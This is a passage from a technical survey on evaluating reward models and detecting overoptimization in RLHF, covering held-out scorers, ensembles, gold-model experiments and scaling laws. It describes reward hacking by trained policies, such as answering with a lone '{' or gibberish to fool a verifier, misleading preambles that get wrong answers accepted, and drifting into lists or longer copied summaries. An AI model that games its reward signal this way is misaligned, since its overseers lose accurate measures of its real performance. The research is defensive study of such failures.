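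*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of a reward model that has high accuracy but fails under strong selection. A policy produces three answers with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. It therefore ranks 92% of random pairs of different answers correctly, although it scores the worst answer highest. Best-of-4 raises the average true value from 0.74 to 0.84, but best-of-100 lowers it to 0.47. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) has a similar example with five answers, where the accuracy works out at 94%. As selection gets stronger, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.68, then falls towards 0.10.

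These are constructed cases, and real reward models may rarely behave so badly. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a task and a learned reward model, using public sets of 32 answers per prompt. Failures among the top-scoring answers were rare, and all occurred in code generation. Ordinary ranking accuracy was also about as good as their own measure of the top ranks at predicting where a limit on n would help. But 32 answers per prompt can only reveal faults in roughly the top 3%, and Gui and colleagues warn against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of answers sampled.

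### How well scores predict results

Scores on fixed test pairs predict the results of mild selection. Malik and colleagues had each of 113 reward models choose among 16 answers from an 8-billion-parameter policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, on seven tests that included mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. But an exploit that occurs in 0.1% of answers appears in only 1.6% of 16-answer sets, so this correlation is weak evidence of how a reward model handles rare exploits.

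The relationship was much weaker in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same starting policy with each of 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimization (PPO) and λ = 0.05. Poor reward models produced poor policies, but among reward models that suited the policy, any RewardBench 2 score between 49.8 and 68.5 led to about the same result. The policies' average score on nine tasks rose from 54.1 to around 60, roughly what direct training on the preference pairs achieves without a reward model.

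Within this plateau, a lower score did not lead to worse results, but that doesn't show that a small reward model is adequate. Malik and colleagues counted the best intermediate checkpoint from each run, so a run that improved and then collapsed would look the same as one that kept improving. The reward model could still have exploits that the policy would find later in training.

They also found that a high-scoring reward model could fail badly if its base model had a different lineage from the policy, or if its training prompts differed from those used in PPO. They therefore call benchmark accuracy necessary but not sufficient for good training, and advise developers to copy a top model's recipe instead of downloading the model itself.

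Other studies find even weaker links. Frick and colleagues report that among top models, a higher RewardBench score now goes with worse results after RLHF. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), Wen and colleagues found a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance. They also found that reward models of similar accuracy could differ in how policies overoptimized against them. This makes it harder to rely on Gao and colleagues' suggestion that reward models with the same validation loss might be equally robust whatever their size. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), moderately accurate reward models produced better language models than the most accurate ones did, as judged by independent models.

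One reason may be that accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) question whether accuracy alone can measure a reward model's value for training. According to Malik and colleagues' summary of the paper, the variance of the scores given to a policy's answers to the same prompt also matters. If a reward model ranks every answer correctly but separates them by only a hundredth of a point, its accuracy is perfect and the policy has almost nothing to learn from. If the optimiser uses the raw scores, the KL penalty would then outweigh the reward.

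Variance also complicates comparisons between reward models of different sizes. After the same number of steps, a policy trained on a low-variance reward model may have moved less from its starting point. If a small reward model matches a large one after equal steps, the large one might still be better at equal KL divergence.

### Which test pairs predict overoptimization

What accuracy shows depends heavily on how the benchmark is built. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared 16 ways of building a test set from the same mathematics problems. For each of 14 public reward models, they selected the answer the model scored highest out of up to 1,024, and plotted the proxy score and the true rate of correct answers against the square root of the KL divergence. They divided the area between the two curves by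 the area under the true one, so a result of zero means that the curves matched throughout.

The table shows how well accuracy on some of these test sets predicted that measure for one policy. An r² of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship.

| Right answers | Wrong answers | r² |
|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from GPT-4 before RLHF (RewardBench's design for mathematics) | 0.03 |
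| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three stylistic versions of one GPT-4o answer | 0.21 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from various models | 0.94 |
| Three, from various models | Three, from various models | 0.94 |

RewardBench's design did badly at least partly because the right answers were easy to recognise by their form. The correct, human-written solutions averaged 219 tokens and the incorrect, machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could do well by favouring short answers. Varied wrong answers remove that shortcut and give the reward model more chances to make a mistake.

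A test set that predicts this measure well is not necessarily the best predictor of PPO results. Kim and colleagues report that a design that tracked overoptimization very closely had an r² of 0.74 with PPO performance, while another design had an r² above 0.83. They see this as an instance of Goodhart's law, but each figure is based on at most 14 reward models, so the difference could also be noise. They could not include larger reward models, so their results do not show whether these better test sets work equally well across model sizes.

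### Verifiers that passed and then failed

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, describe a model that improved on a fixed set and then failed in training. They studied verifiers, which compare a policy's answer to a mathematics problem with a reference answer and accept or reject it. Hand-written rules checked each answer first, and a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters rechecked the answers that the rules rejected.

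Fine-tuning improved this verifier on the fixed set. Its precision, the share of accepted answers that were correct, rose from 0.68 to 0.73. Its recall, the share of correct answers it accepted, rose from 0.49 to 0.62. Huang and colleagues then used it to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. After about 450 iterations the reward rose sharply, but GPT-4o's ratings of the policy's answers did not rise with it, and later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single character such as "{", or with long stretches of gibberish.

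Even the best checkpoint from this run averaged 55.6% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.3% for the verifier before fine-tuning and 55.0% for the rules alone. Testing on the fixed set did not reveal the problem because the set contained ordinary answers from a strong reasoning model, which would rarely answer "{".

Huang and colleagues next tested verifiers directly with 13 kinds of deceptive answer. Two verifiers had the same precision on the fixed set, 0.90, but the one with the higher recall (0.86 against 0.78) was far easier to deceive. It accepted 22.1% of wrong answers that began with a misleading preamble, and the other, xVerify-3B, accepted 0.2%. When the researchers trained a policy with xVerify-3B, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's judgement throughout training.

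A small verifier was harder to fool than a much larger one. A version of xVerify with 0.5 billion parameters accepted at most 0.4% of the answers in any of the six representative categories, whereas a 72-billion-parameter mathematics model accepted 37.8% in one of them. Huang and colleagues think size matters less than the fact that xVerify gives its verdict directly, while the weaker verifiers first write out reasoning that deceptive text can influence. An ordinary reward model also gives its score directly, but it has no reference answer to check against, so it may be less robust.

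The original 1.5-billion-parameter verifier accepted 23.6% of the empty-symbol answers, yet no reward hacking appeared when Huang and colleagues trained with it. They suspect that their policy was too weak to find the fault. If so, the verifier that gave the better training result had an exploitable fault that training did not reveal.

### Measuring again on the trained policy's answers

A developer can make the same measurements much more informative by taking them on answers from the policy after training. The developer saves the policy at several KL divergences, say 2, 5 and 10 nats, and samples many answers to each prompt. The developer then sorts the answers by proxy score, divides them into tenths, and has people or the teacher judge some from each tenth. For a fixed labelling budget, the slides for *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* recommend more answers per prompt rather than more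 prompts.

Judging answers from the reference policy would probably miss the exploit in the earlier KL example. After training at λ = 0.2, the exploit makes up 1.5% of answers, so a sample of 100 has a 77% chance of containing it. The exploit makes up about 15% of the trained policy's top tenth of answers by proxy score, and 100 judgements there would almost certainly find it. To find rarer exploits, the developer has to look at the top 1% or 0.1%.

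Pairwise accuracy can fall harmlessly on a trained policy's answers, because they tend to resemble one another and the comparisons become closer. A more useful measure is the average gold reward of the answers the reward model scores highest, minus the average for all answers to the same prompt. If the difference is negative, choosing the highest-scoring answers does worse than choosing at random.

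In the clearest failure that Gui and colleagues found, a reward model scored mathematics answers without seeing the questions. The 1% of answers it scored highest were correct 3.1 percentage points less often than average, compared with 5.4 points more often when it saw the questions. Accuracy peaked at best-of-4 and had dropped six points by best-of-256. The failure went away when they put a masked question back in place, so the unfamiliar format probably caused it. A reward model that works in one format may therefore not work in another.

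For a distilled model, a developer should watch agreement with the teacher in the top tenth as KL divergence grows. If agreement falls there but holds steady elsewhere, the policy is moving towards answers that the student scores inaccurately. Average scores can hide this. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) criticises comparisons of mean proxy and gold rewards for the same reason, and compares their full distributions every 300 training steps instead. But two reward models can have identical score distributions and still give high scores to different answers, so the developer also needs to compare their scores on each answer.

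### What a fixed-set score can rule out

A bad score can be enough to reject a small reward model for a particular use. If its accuracy is close to chance in a domain where the policy will train, its rewards will give the policy little useful signal there. The poor PPO results at the low end of RewardBench 2 support this. Scoring far below a larger model on pairs where style and substance conflict is also a good reason to reject it, unless the developer can control style in some other way. If the model accepts a known exploit, such as a lone "{", it has an error that training could exploit. Whether training reaches that error depends on the policy and the KL budget, as the original 1.5-billion-parameter verifier showed, but few developers would want to rely on a policy being too weak to find it.

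No score on fixed test pairs, however high, is enough to accept a small reward model. If m answers from the reference policy contain no exploit, the 95% upper limit on the exploit's frequency is about 3/m. RewardBench has 5,970 answers. Even if they all came from the reference policy and the reward model made no mistakes on them, an exploit could still have a frequency of 0.05%. With a one-point advantage and λ = 0.1, training would raise that to 92%. To be confident that the frequency after training stays below 1%, the developer would need about 6.5 million answers without a single exploit, and even more if λ were lower.

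## Scoring the policy with a held-out reward model

Sampling from the trained policy reveals its exploits, but people can judge only a limited number of answers. A held-out reward model, one that was not used in training, can score all of them. If the policy has learned to exploit errors specific to the reward model it trained on, its scores should rise less on the held-out model than on the training one.

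### The procedure

The test comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022), which adapted the usual split between training and test data. The developer divides the preference pairs into two halves and trains one reward model on each. It is safest to keep pairs that share a prompt in the same half. The developer then trains the policy against the first model only, saving a copy at regular intervals. Each copy answers the same set of new prompts, and both models score the answers. The two scores start together when plotted against KL divergence and may later separate.

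The developer must not use the second model to make any decision about the run. If the developer uses its score to choose λ or the stopping point, the chosen policy will tend to be one that the second model overrates.

Splitting the data makes both reward models a little worse. Halving the number of comparisons lowers accuracy by about one percentage point or less, according to a formula that Bai and colleagues fitted to their helpfulness data. If the developer later retrains the reward model on all the data, the model in use will also differ slightly from the one tested. Distillation avoids the need to split the data, because the teacher can label a second set of pairs. A developer using a public reward model usually has no data to split and has to find another reward model to act as scorer.

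### Putting the scores on one scale

Raw scores from two reward models aren't comparable because the zero of each scale is arbitrary. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the zero can even differ between prompts, since adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss. The cleanest correction is therefore to sample several answers to each prompt from the reference policy and subtract their average score. Bai and colleagues subtracted each model's average score over several thousand held-out samples, which is enough for comparing average gains on a fixed set of prompts.

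The models' scores can also differ in spread. Suppose the average score rises during training from 1.2 to 3.6 under the first model and from −0.5 to 3.5 under the second. Suppose also that the scores of reference answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 0.8 under the first model and 2 under the second. The gains are then 3 and 2 standard deviations, so a third of the first model's gain is missing from the second, even though the second model's average rose by more points (4 against 2.4).

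Dividing by the standard deviation discards some information. Under either model, a difference of one raw point means a predicted 73% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred, so raw gains would be comparable if both models were well calibrated. But Bai and colleagues found that calibration got worse at high scores, and training moves the policy toward high scores.

A third option is the win rate, the share of prompts on which the policy's answer scores higher than the reference policy's. It depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching the scale doesn't affect it, but it levels off near 100%. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread for both policies, gains of 3 and 2 standard deviations become win rates of 98% and 92%, which makes a large difference look small.

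All of these measures are averages, so comparing the highest-scoring answers separately is useful, as it is with a distilled model and its teacher. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs a reward function and measures how far it agrees with the original on which answers belong in the top 10%.

### What Bai and colleagues found

Bai and colleagues used models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs, they trained policies of all seven sizes against a 52-billion-parameter reward model. In the other, they trained each policy against a reward model of its own size. Held-out reward models of all seven sizes then scored every policy, giving 49 evaluations per set.

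The two scores agreed closely at first but eventually separated in every case, with the held-out score lower. Bai and colleagues put the separation at about 150,000 training samples. They set the penalty coefficient λ to 0.001, so even a divergence of 100 nats would have lowered the policy's reward by only 0.1 points, and they thought the penalty might be unnecessary. The experiment therefore shows what happens when the penalty barely constrains the policy. With a stronger penalty, the scores might never have separated. Bai and colleagues also capped answers at 32 tokens, which left little room for exploits that depend on length or elaborate formatting.

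They concluded that larger reward models are more robust than smaller ones. Policies trained against small reward models scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter model, and comparison with the runs trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model suggests that the reward model's size was the cause. This is direct evidence on compression, but the comparison favours the large model. The final scorer was the same size as the reward model in the better runs and probably shared some of its errors, so part of the advantage could be agreement between two similar models. Nearly all the preference data also came from 52-billion-parameter models, so the small policies' answers were unlike the data that every reward model was trained on. Some of the runs also became unstable and had to stop early.

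Their other evidence is that larger held-out models gave bigger score differences between strong and weak policies. This suggests that larger models are better at telling policies apart, but it doesn't directly show that they are harder to exploit.

Bai and colleagues say that the experiments are not conclusive, because the two reward models may fail in the same way. They illustrate this possible failure with a test question that pairs an honest admission of ignorance with a fluent answer that claims to have searched the web and wrongly puts the number of US presidential electors at 270. Their reward models scored the fluent answer much higher. A policy that learned to write such answers would score higher on the proxy and probably on the held-out model too.

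### The same test with best-of-n

In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) applied the test to best-of-n sampling, which requires no reinforcement learning. They trained two reward models on separate sets of 10,000 pairs and sampled 256 answers to each of 100 prompts. They used the first model to select the best of n answers and the second to rescore it. With a standard reward model of 3 billion parameters, the gap between the two scores widened as n grew.

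The gap widened much less with what Go and colleagues call a compositional model. An existing language model rates each answer on 13 features, such as relevance and readability, and a logistic regression combines these ratings and the answer's length into one score. Only 14 coefficients depend on the preference data, which the researchers argue makes the model less sensitive to which pairs it was trained on.

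In *Dataset Featurization*, Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on HH-RLHF and on SHP, a dataset of answers written by people. They replaced the expert-chosen features with ones that a language model found in the data, and had GPT-4 rate the answers on each feature. On HH-RLHF, the gaps were similar to those with the expert features. On SHP, they were smaller, and smallest with five features. The table gives the other SHP results. The win rate is how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the chosen answer to a random one.

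| Features | Accuracy on test pairs | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5, discovered | 61.9% | 65.1% |
| 14, discovered | 65.8% | 68.5% |
| 50, discovered | 67.9% | 55.0% |
| 14, chosen by experts | 65.9% | 56.2% |

The five-feature model had the lowest accuracy and the smallest gap, and it chose better answers than the most accurate model. Bravansky and colleagues suspect that the models with more features fitted noise in the SHP preferences. In this case the held-out test revealed a weakness that accuracy did not, although it did not identify the model with the highest win rate.

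These reward models are small only in the number of coefficients they fit, because they rely on GPT-4's ratings. Both halves of the data use those ratings, so any fault in them affects both models equally and leaves no gap between their scores. If GPT-4 overrates a confident tone, both models will too. On SHP, Bravansky and colleagues also compared their models with an outside reward model trained on more varied data. All of them diverged widely from it, including those that agreed well with the model fitted to the other half of the data. Go and colleagues found more encouraging results, with outside models staying closer to the compositional models than to the standard one.

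### Why a gap tells more than agreement

Suppose both reward models are on the gold standard's scale, so that each score is the gold reward plus an error. When the policy changes, the gold gain appears in both scores and cancels in the difference:

rise in first score − rise in second score = rise in first error − rise in second error

The gap is therefore zero if both errors rise equally, however large they are. In the benign case from the discussion of KL budgets, the proxy score rose by 4.47 points at 8 nats, and 0.89 points of that rise were error.

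| Share of the error variance common to both models | Rise in held-out score | Gap | Rise in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.58 | 0.89 | 3.58 |
| Half | 4.02 | 0.45 | 3.58 |
| All | 4.47 | 0 | 3.58 |

The policy is identical in all three rows. Only the choice of scorer changes, and with it the apparent safety of the reward model.

The first row also shows that a gap between the two scores does not prove overoptimization. The policy has gained some reward from the proxy's errors, but its answers are still improving, and the held-out score rises at a constant 80% of the proxy's rate. A ratio that falls during training is more worrying, and a held-out score that falls while the proxy's rises is worse still.

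A gap can also appear without any exploit if the second model is wrong. A weak scorer may give a real improvement too low a score, especially if the new answers look unlike its training data. Developers who find a gap should therefore have people read some of the answers on which the two models disagree most. This takes far less work than judging a random sample, because the disagreement shows which answers to check.

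Even with false alarms, a gap between the two models' scores is usually stronger evidence than agreement. Suppose a developer starts with a 50% probability that the policy is exploiting the reward model, and the held-out model shows a gap in 40% of cases with exploitation and 5% of cases without it. Finding a gap raises the probability of exploitation to 89%, while finding none lowers it only to 39%. For agreement to be as informative, the held-out model would have to miss few exploits, so its errors would need to be largely independent of the proxy's.

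### Four scorers to isolate the effect of size

Bai and colleagues' held-out model was trained on different data from the proxy. To learn whether compression caused a problem, a developer could score one policy with four held-out models, each differing from the small proxy in a different way. This design is a proposal, and the interpretation of its results is based on reasoning rather than on an experiment that used all four models.

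| Held-out scorer | What differs from the proxy | What a smaller gain would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Same size, new seed | Random starting weights and order of the data | The policy exploits accidents of one training run |
| Same size, other data | The preference pairs | The policy exploits peculiarities of the first set of labels |
| Larger, same data | The size of the base model | The policy exploits errors that small models share |
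| Same size, another family | How the base model was pretrained | The policy exploits errors inherited from the base model |

The new-seed scorer is the baseline, because the other scorers also differ from the proxy in seed. For example, the policy's score might rise by 3 standard deviations on the proxy, 2.7 on the new-seed scorer, 2.6 on the other-data scorer and 2.5 on the other-family scorer, but only 1.5 on the larger scorer. The most likely explanation would then be size, meaning that the small models all score something too highly that the larger one does not.

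If the policy's score from the other-family model has also risen by only 1.5, the result can be explained without size. A larger model from the same series comes from its own pretraining run, so it differs from the proxy in more than size. Training several scorers of each kind would show how much the gains vary by chance, and with small reward models this takes little compute.

If the scores from all four scorers keep rising with the proxy's, the developer has ruled out several kinds of exploit but has not yet shown that the small model is sufficient. To show that, the developer would have to train a second policy against a larger reward model to the same KL divergence, then score both policies with models that were not used to train either one. Using the second policy's own reward model as the judge would repeat the bias in the comparison by Bai and colleagues.

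### How much reward models' errors overlap

Experiments with ensembles give the best evidence on shared errors. An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models into one reward. If the models err independently, an answer that one of them overrates will usually get low scores from the rest, so the policy gains little from it. An exploit that still works on the ensemble works on most of its members, and using any of those members as the held-out scorer would not have revealed it.

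In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) reported encouraging results from training a 1.4-billion-parameter policy with ensembles of five reward models. The models in each ensemble were the same size (7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters) and differed only in random seed. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the preference labels and served as the gold standard. In most experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They combined the five scores by averaging them, taking the lowest, or taking the average minus a penalty proportional to the scores' variance.

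In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers (a KL divergence of 8.4 nats), taking the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models or penalising variance between their scores prevented overoptimization. Averaging the scores did not prevent it when the labels were noisy. For the 44-million-parameter models, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In PPO, taking the lowest score or penalising variance prevented overoptimization with a KL coefficient of only 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 and produced a noticeably worse policy.

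Coste and colleagues also tracked how far the five models disagreed. When the policy trained on their average score, the variance between their scores grew nearly threefold with clean labels and about 2.5-fold with noisy ones. Even a scorer that differs only in its seed can therefore give some warning. When the objective penalised variance, the variance grew by only about 20%. Low disagreement in that case is partly a result of the objective, so a developer cannot use it as independent evidence that the policy is sound.

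Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs. For summaries of Reddit posts, the standard deviation was at most 0.8 points at each size.

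The reward models differed much more once one of them selected the answers. The table shows how much the average score rose when a reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, measured by that model and by two kinds of held-out model.

| Size of reward models | Rise by the selecting model's own score | Rise by models from the same pretraining run | Rise by models from other pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
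| 220 million | 1.39 | 1.32 | 1.11 |
| 770 million | 2.12 | 1.96 | 1.56 |
| 3 billion | 2.21 | 1.96 | 1.68 |

A held-out model from the same pretraining run showed only 27% to 47% of the gap that models from other runs did. The main practical lesson is that fine-tuning the same base model again, the obvious way to get a scorer, can miss much of the gap. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that Bai and colleagues' design may also have understated reward hacking, because both of its reward models came from base models with the same pretraining data.

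The larger reward models did no better in this test. Between 20% and 26% of the rise failed to carry over to models from other runs, with no clear trend by size. But best-of-64 is mild selection, at about 3.2 nats, and the results under reinforcement learning were very different. The next table shows the summarisation policy's score after training at λ = 0.01, measured by a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data.

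| Reward used in training | 220 million | 770 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | −1.78 | 1.43 | 1.73 |
| Average of five, same pretraining run | −1.31 | 1.56 | 2.36 |
| Average of five, different pretraining runs | −0.82 | 2.04 | 2.37 |

At λ = 0.1, a single 220-million-parameter model had produced a policy that scored −0.40, so weakening the penalty made the policy much worse. Five small models from different pretraining runs recovered part of the loss, but still did far worse than one 770-million-parameter model. The small models evidently shared errors that the larger model did not make, so a developer who compared the small models with each other would have seen only part of the problem.

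The larger T5 scorer also missed some faults. Eisenstein and colleagues used PaLM 2, a different language model that had not been trained on the preference data, to compare the answers of policies trained on the 3-billion-parameter reward models. PaLM 2's judgements revealed more reward hacking than the T5 scores did, with win rates that fell as KL divergence grew. A larger model trained on the same preferences can therefore miss faults that a model with different training detects.

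Some exploits survived even when the reward models in an ensemble came from different pretraining runs. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy to be helpful, about half of its answers became lists, both when the ensemble supplied the reward and when three of its five members did so individually. Only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, and people had chosen and rejected them about equally often. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more from the original. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The researchers attribute these exploits to the policy moving far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolated in the same mistaken way. A developer who scored such a policy with five held-out reward models could therefore have seen all five scores rise despite the exploits.

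The results of Coste and colleagues are probably more favourable because a reward model supplied their labels. Much of the proxies' error then came from random label noise and chance variation in training, which ensembles handle well. Reward models trained on human preferences may share more mistakes. Later researchers have reduced the computation that ensembles need, for example by putting several output layers on one shared network, as *UMM-RM* (2025) describes. Members that share most of their weights are likely to share even more of their errors, so they make poor held-out scorers for one another.

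A held-out scorer from a different developer and base model should share fewer errors with the proxy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two language models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they pick the same wrong answer more often if they share a developer or base architecture. This agreement is also higher among more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models' mistakes become more similar as capability increases, and suggests that changing the architecture may not be enough to reverse the trend. Both papers study language models answering questions, so their results may not fully apply to reward models. If they do, a better held-out scorer will make fewer mistakes, but the proxy will share a larger proportion of them.

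## Measuring against a gold reward model

A held-out reward model is also imperfect, so when it disagrees with the proxy, the developer still has to find out which one is wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem in experiments by using the set-up mentioned earlier, in which they train smaller proxies on a large reward model's labels. They treat this large "gold" model as correct and also use it to score the policies trained on the proxies. Any difference between a proxy and the gold model is then the proxy's error by definition, and researchers can measure it on as many answers as they like without paying for human judgements.

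### The synthetic design

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward model. A policy wrote two answers to each prompt, and the answer with the higher gold score counted as preferred. The researchers made 100,000 comparisons this way, kept a tenth for validation, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They trained two smaller proxies but dropped them because their accuracy was close to chance. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or PPO with λ = 0, and scored the results with the gold model.

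To compare the scores, the researchers shifted every reward model's scale so that the initial policy averaged zero, and gave the gold scores a variance of one. Because the labels record which answer won but not by how much, a proxy trained on them can be badly over- or underconfident. The researchers corrected for this by multiplying each proxy's scores by the constant that best reproduced the gold model's preference probabilities on a validation set. The proxy-gold gap is the difference between the resulting proxy and gold scores.

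Labels made this way are cleaner than human ones because the gold model is always consistent. The researchers got noisier results when they drew each label at random. The curves they fitted therefore describe proxies trained on unusually consistent data.

### The two curves

Write d for the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows one formula for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

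best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β come from fitting the curves to data and depend on the proxy's size and training set. Roughly, α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly further optimisation erodes it.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning it is α − β ln d − β, which is zero at d = exp(α/β − 1). Substituting these values of d into the formulas gives the height of each peak.

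| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence at the peak | (α/2β)² | exp(2α/β − 2) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times that at the peak | about 7.4 times that at the peak |

(A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum best-of-n score, but that is the peak's position on the d axis.)

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers (about 6 nats), then found that it also predicted the gold scores at up to 60,000 answers (about 10 nats). By contrast, they chose the reinforcement learning formula by comparing several candidates on data they already had. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right very close to the starting point.

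They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, which eventually grew roughly in proportion to d and kept rising after the gold score had started to fall.

### Why a test at low KL barely separates two proxies

Under reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for proxies of every size, while β fell steadily as they grew. A small proxy and a large one should therefore produce almost the same gold scores at first and diverge later. To see how much later, take the illustrative values α = 1 for both, with β = 0.5 for the small proxy and 0.4 for the large one.

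| KL divergence (nats) | Gold score, small proxy | Gold score, large proxy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.31 | 1.45 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 1.34 | 1.71 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 1.12 | 1.79 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.16 | 1.54 | 1.38 |

The small proxy's curve peaks at 1.36 after 7.4 nats, and the large proxy's peaks at 1.79 after 20 nats. If the developer accepts a loss of 0.2, the small proxy is sufficient up to a budget of about 5.5 nats.

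The difference is 0.1 · d ln d, which is about 0.14 at 4 nats and ten times as large at 50. Suppose each policy answers every test prompt once and the gold scores are independent, with a standard deviation of 1. For the difference to equal two standard errors, the developer needs about 416 prompts at 4 nats and five at 50. These numbers account only for noise from sampling answers. Two training runs with different seeds could easily differ by 0.14, so at 4 nats the developer would also need several runs per proxy.

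Extrapolating from measurements at low KL is risky because different formulas can agree there. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained policies directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. The reinforcement learning formula fitted their results well, but the best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about equally well.

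These two formulas can make very different predictions. A quadratic that matches the small proxy's gold scores at 1 and 4 nats stays within 0.05 of the proxy's gold scores between those points. But it peaks at 3.8 nats, while the true curve in this example peaks at 7.4, and it predicts a gold score of −7.8 at 50 nats, where the true value is 0.16. The developer would have to train further to learn which formula was right.

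A run may not take long to reach a high KL. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. On that pattern, a run that has reached 4 nats would reach 50 nats at about 3.5 times the step count.

KL budgets don't carry over from one optimisation method to another. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling for both improvement and overoptimisation. When the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Testing a reward model with best-of-n at 8 nats therefore doesn't show whether it is adequate for reinforcement learning at 8 nats.

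### Proxy size, data and policy size

More data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training again on the same comparisons helped less than adding new ones. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.684, compared with 0.693 for guessing, while one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655.

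Gao and colleagues suggested that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimisation. If so, a developer who can't afford a large reward model could compensate by training a smaller one on more data. They plotted validation loss against the gold score after best-of-1000 sampling and called the result weak evidence in favour. The plot covers only one level of selection, so it can't show whether models with equal loss remain equally robust under harder optimisation.

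*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used language models as judges of short stories. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge labelled pairs of stories, and proxies with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters learned from the labels. Each proxy then chose between pairs of new stories written by a policy, which learned from those choices. Proxies that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed test set than proxies that gave only the verdict. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained on the verdict-only proxies reached higher peak ratings from the gold judge. The two kinds of proxy were also trained differently, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, but it does show that accuracy can't be used to compare robustness across different kinds of reward model.

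Judge size still mattered a good deal. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, verdict-only judges of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters led to peak gold ratings of 1488, 1549 and 1719 on an Elo scale. By the usual Elo formula, the gold judge would prefer a story from the policy trained with the 14-billion judge to one from the policy trained with the 4-billion judge about 79% of the time. A reward model as large as the policy was not sufficient by this standard. But Raychev and colleagues compared the policies over the same training period, not at equal KL, so policies trained with larger judges may have scored higher partly because they had moved further from the starting policy.

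Policy size had little effect on overoptimization in Gao and colleagues' work. They trained policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy, and later repeated the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter proxy. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less, but both policies peaked at almost the same KL, with nearly the same proxy-gold gap. The researchers had expected the larger one to overoptimize sooner.

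Results from only two policy sizes are weak evidence that a reward model will hold up when the policy is upgraded. Raychev and colleagues' results were closer to the original expectation. Under a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the gold rating peaked at around step 320 for the 4-billion policy and around step 130 for the 8-billion policy. The two findings may be compatible because steps and KL are different measures, although in Gao and colleagues' runs the larger policy had moved less after the same number of steps.

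### The KL penalty as early stopping

To study the penalty, Gao and colleagues varied λ with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL, the gold score was the same whatever the value of λ. A higher λ made the run settle at a lower KL, much like stopping it early.

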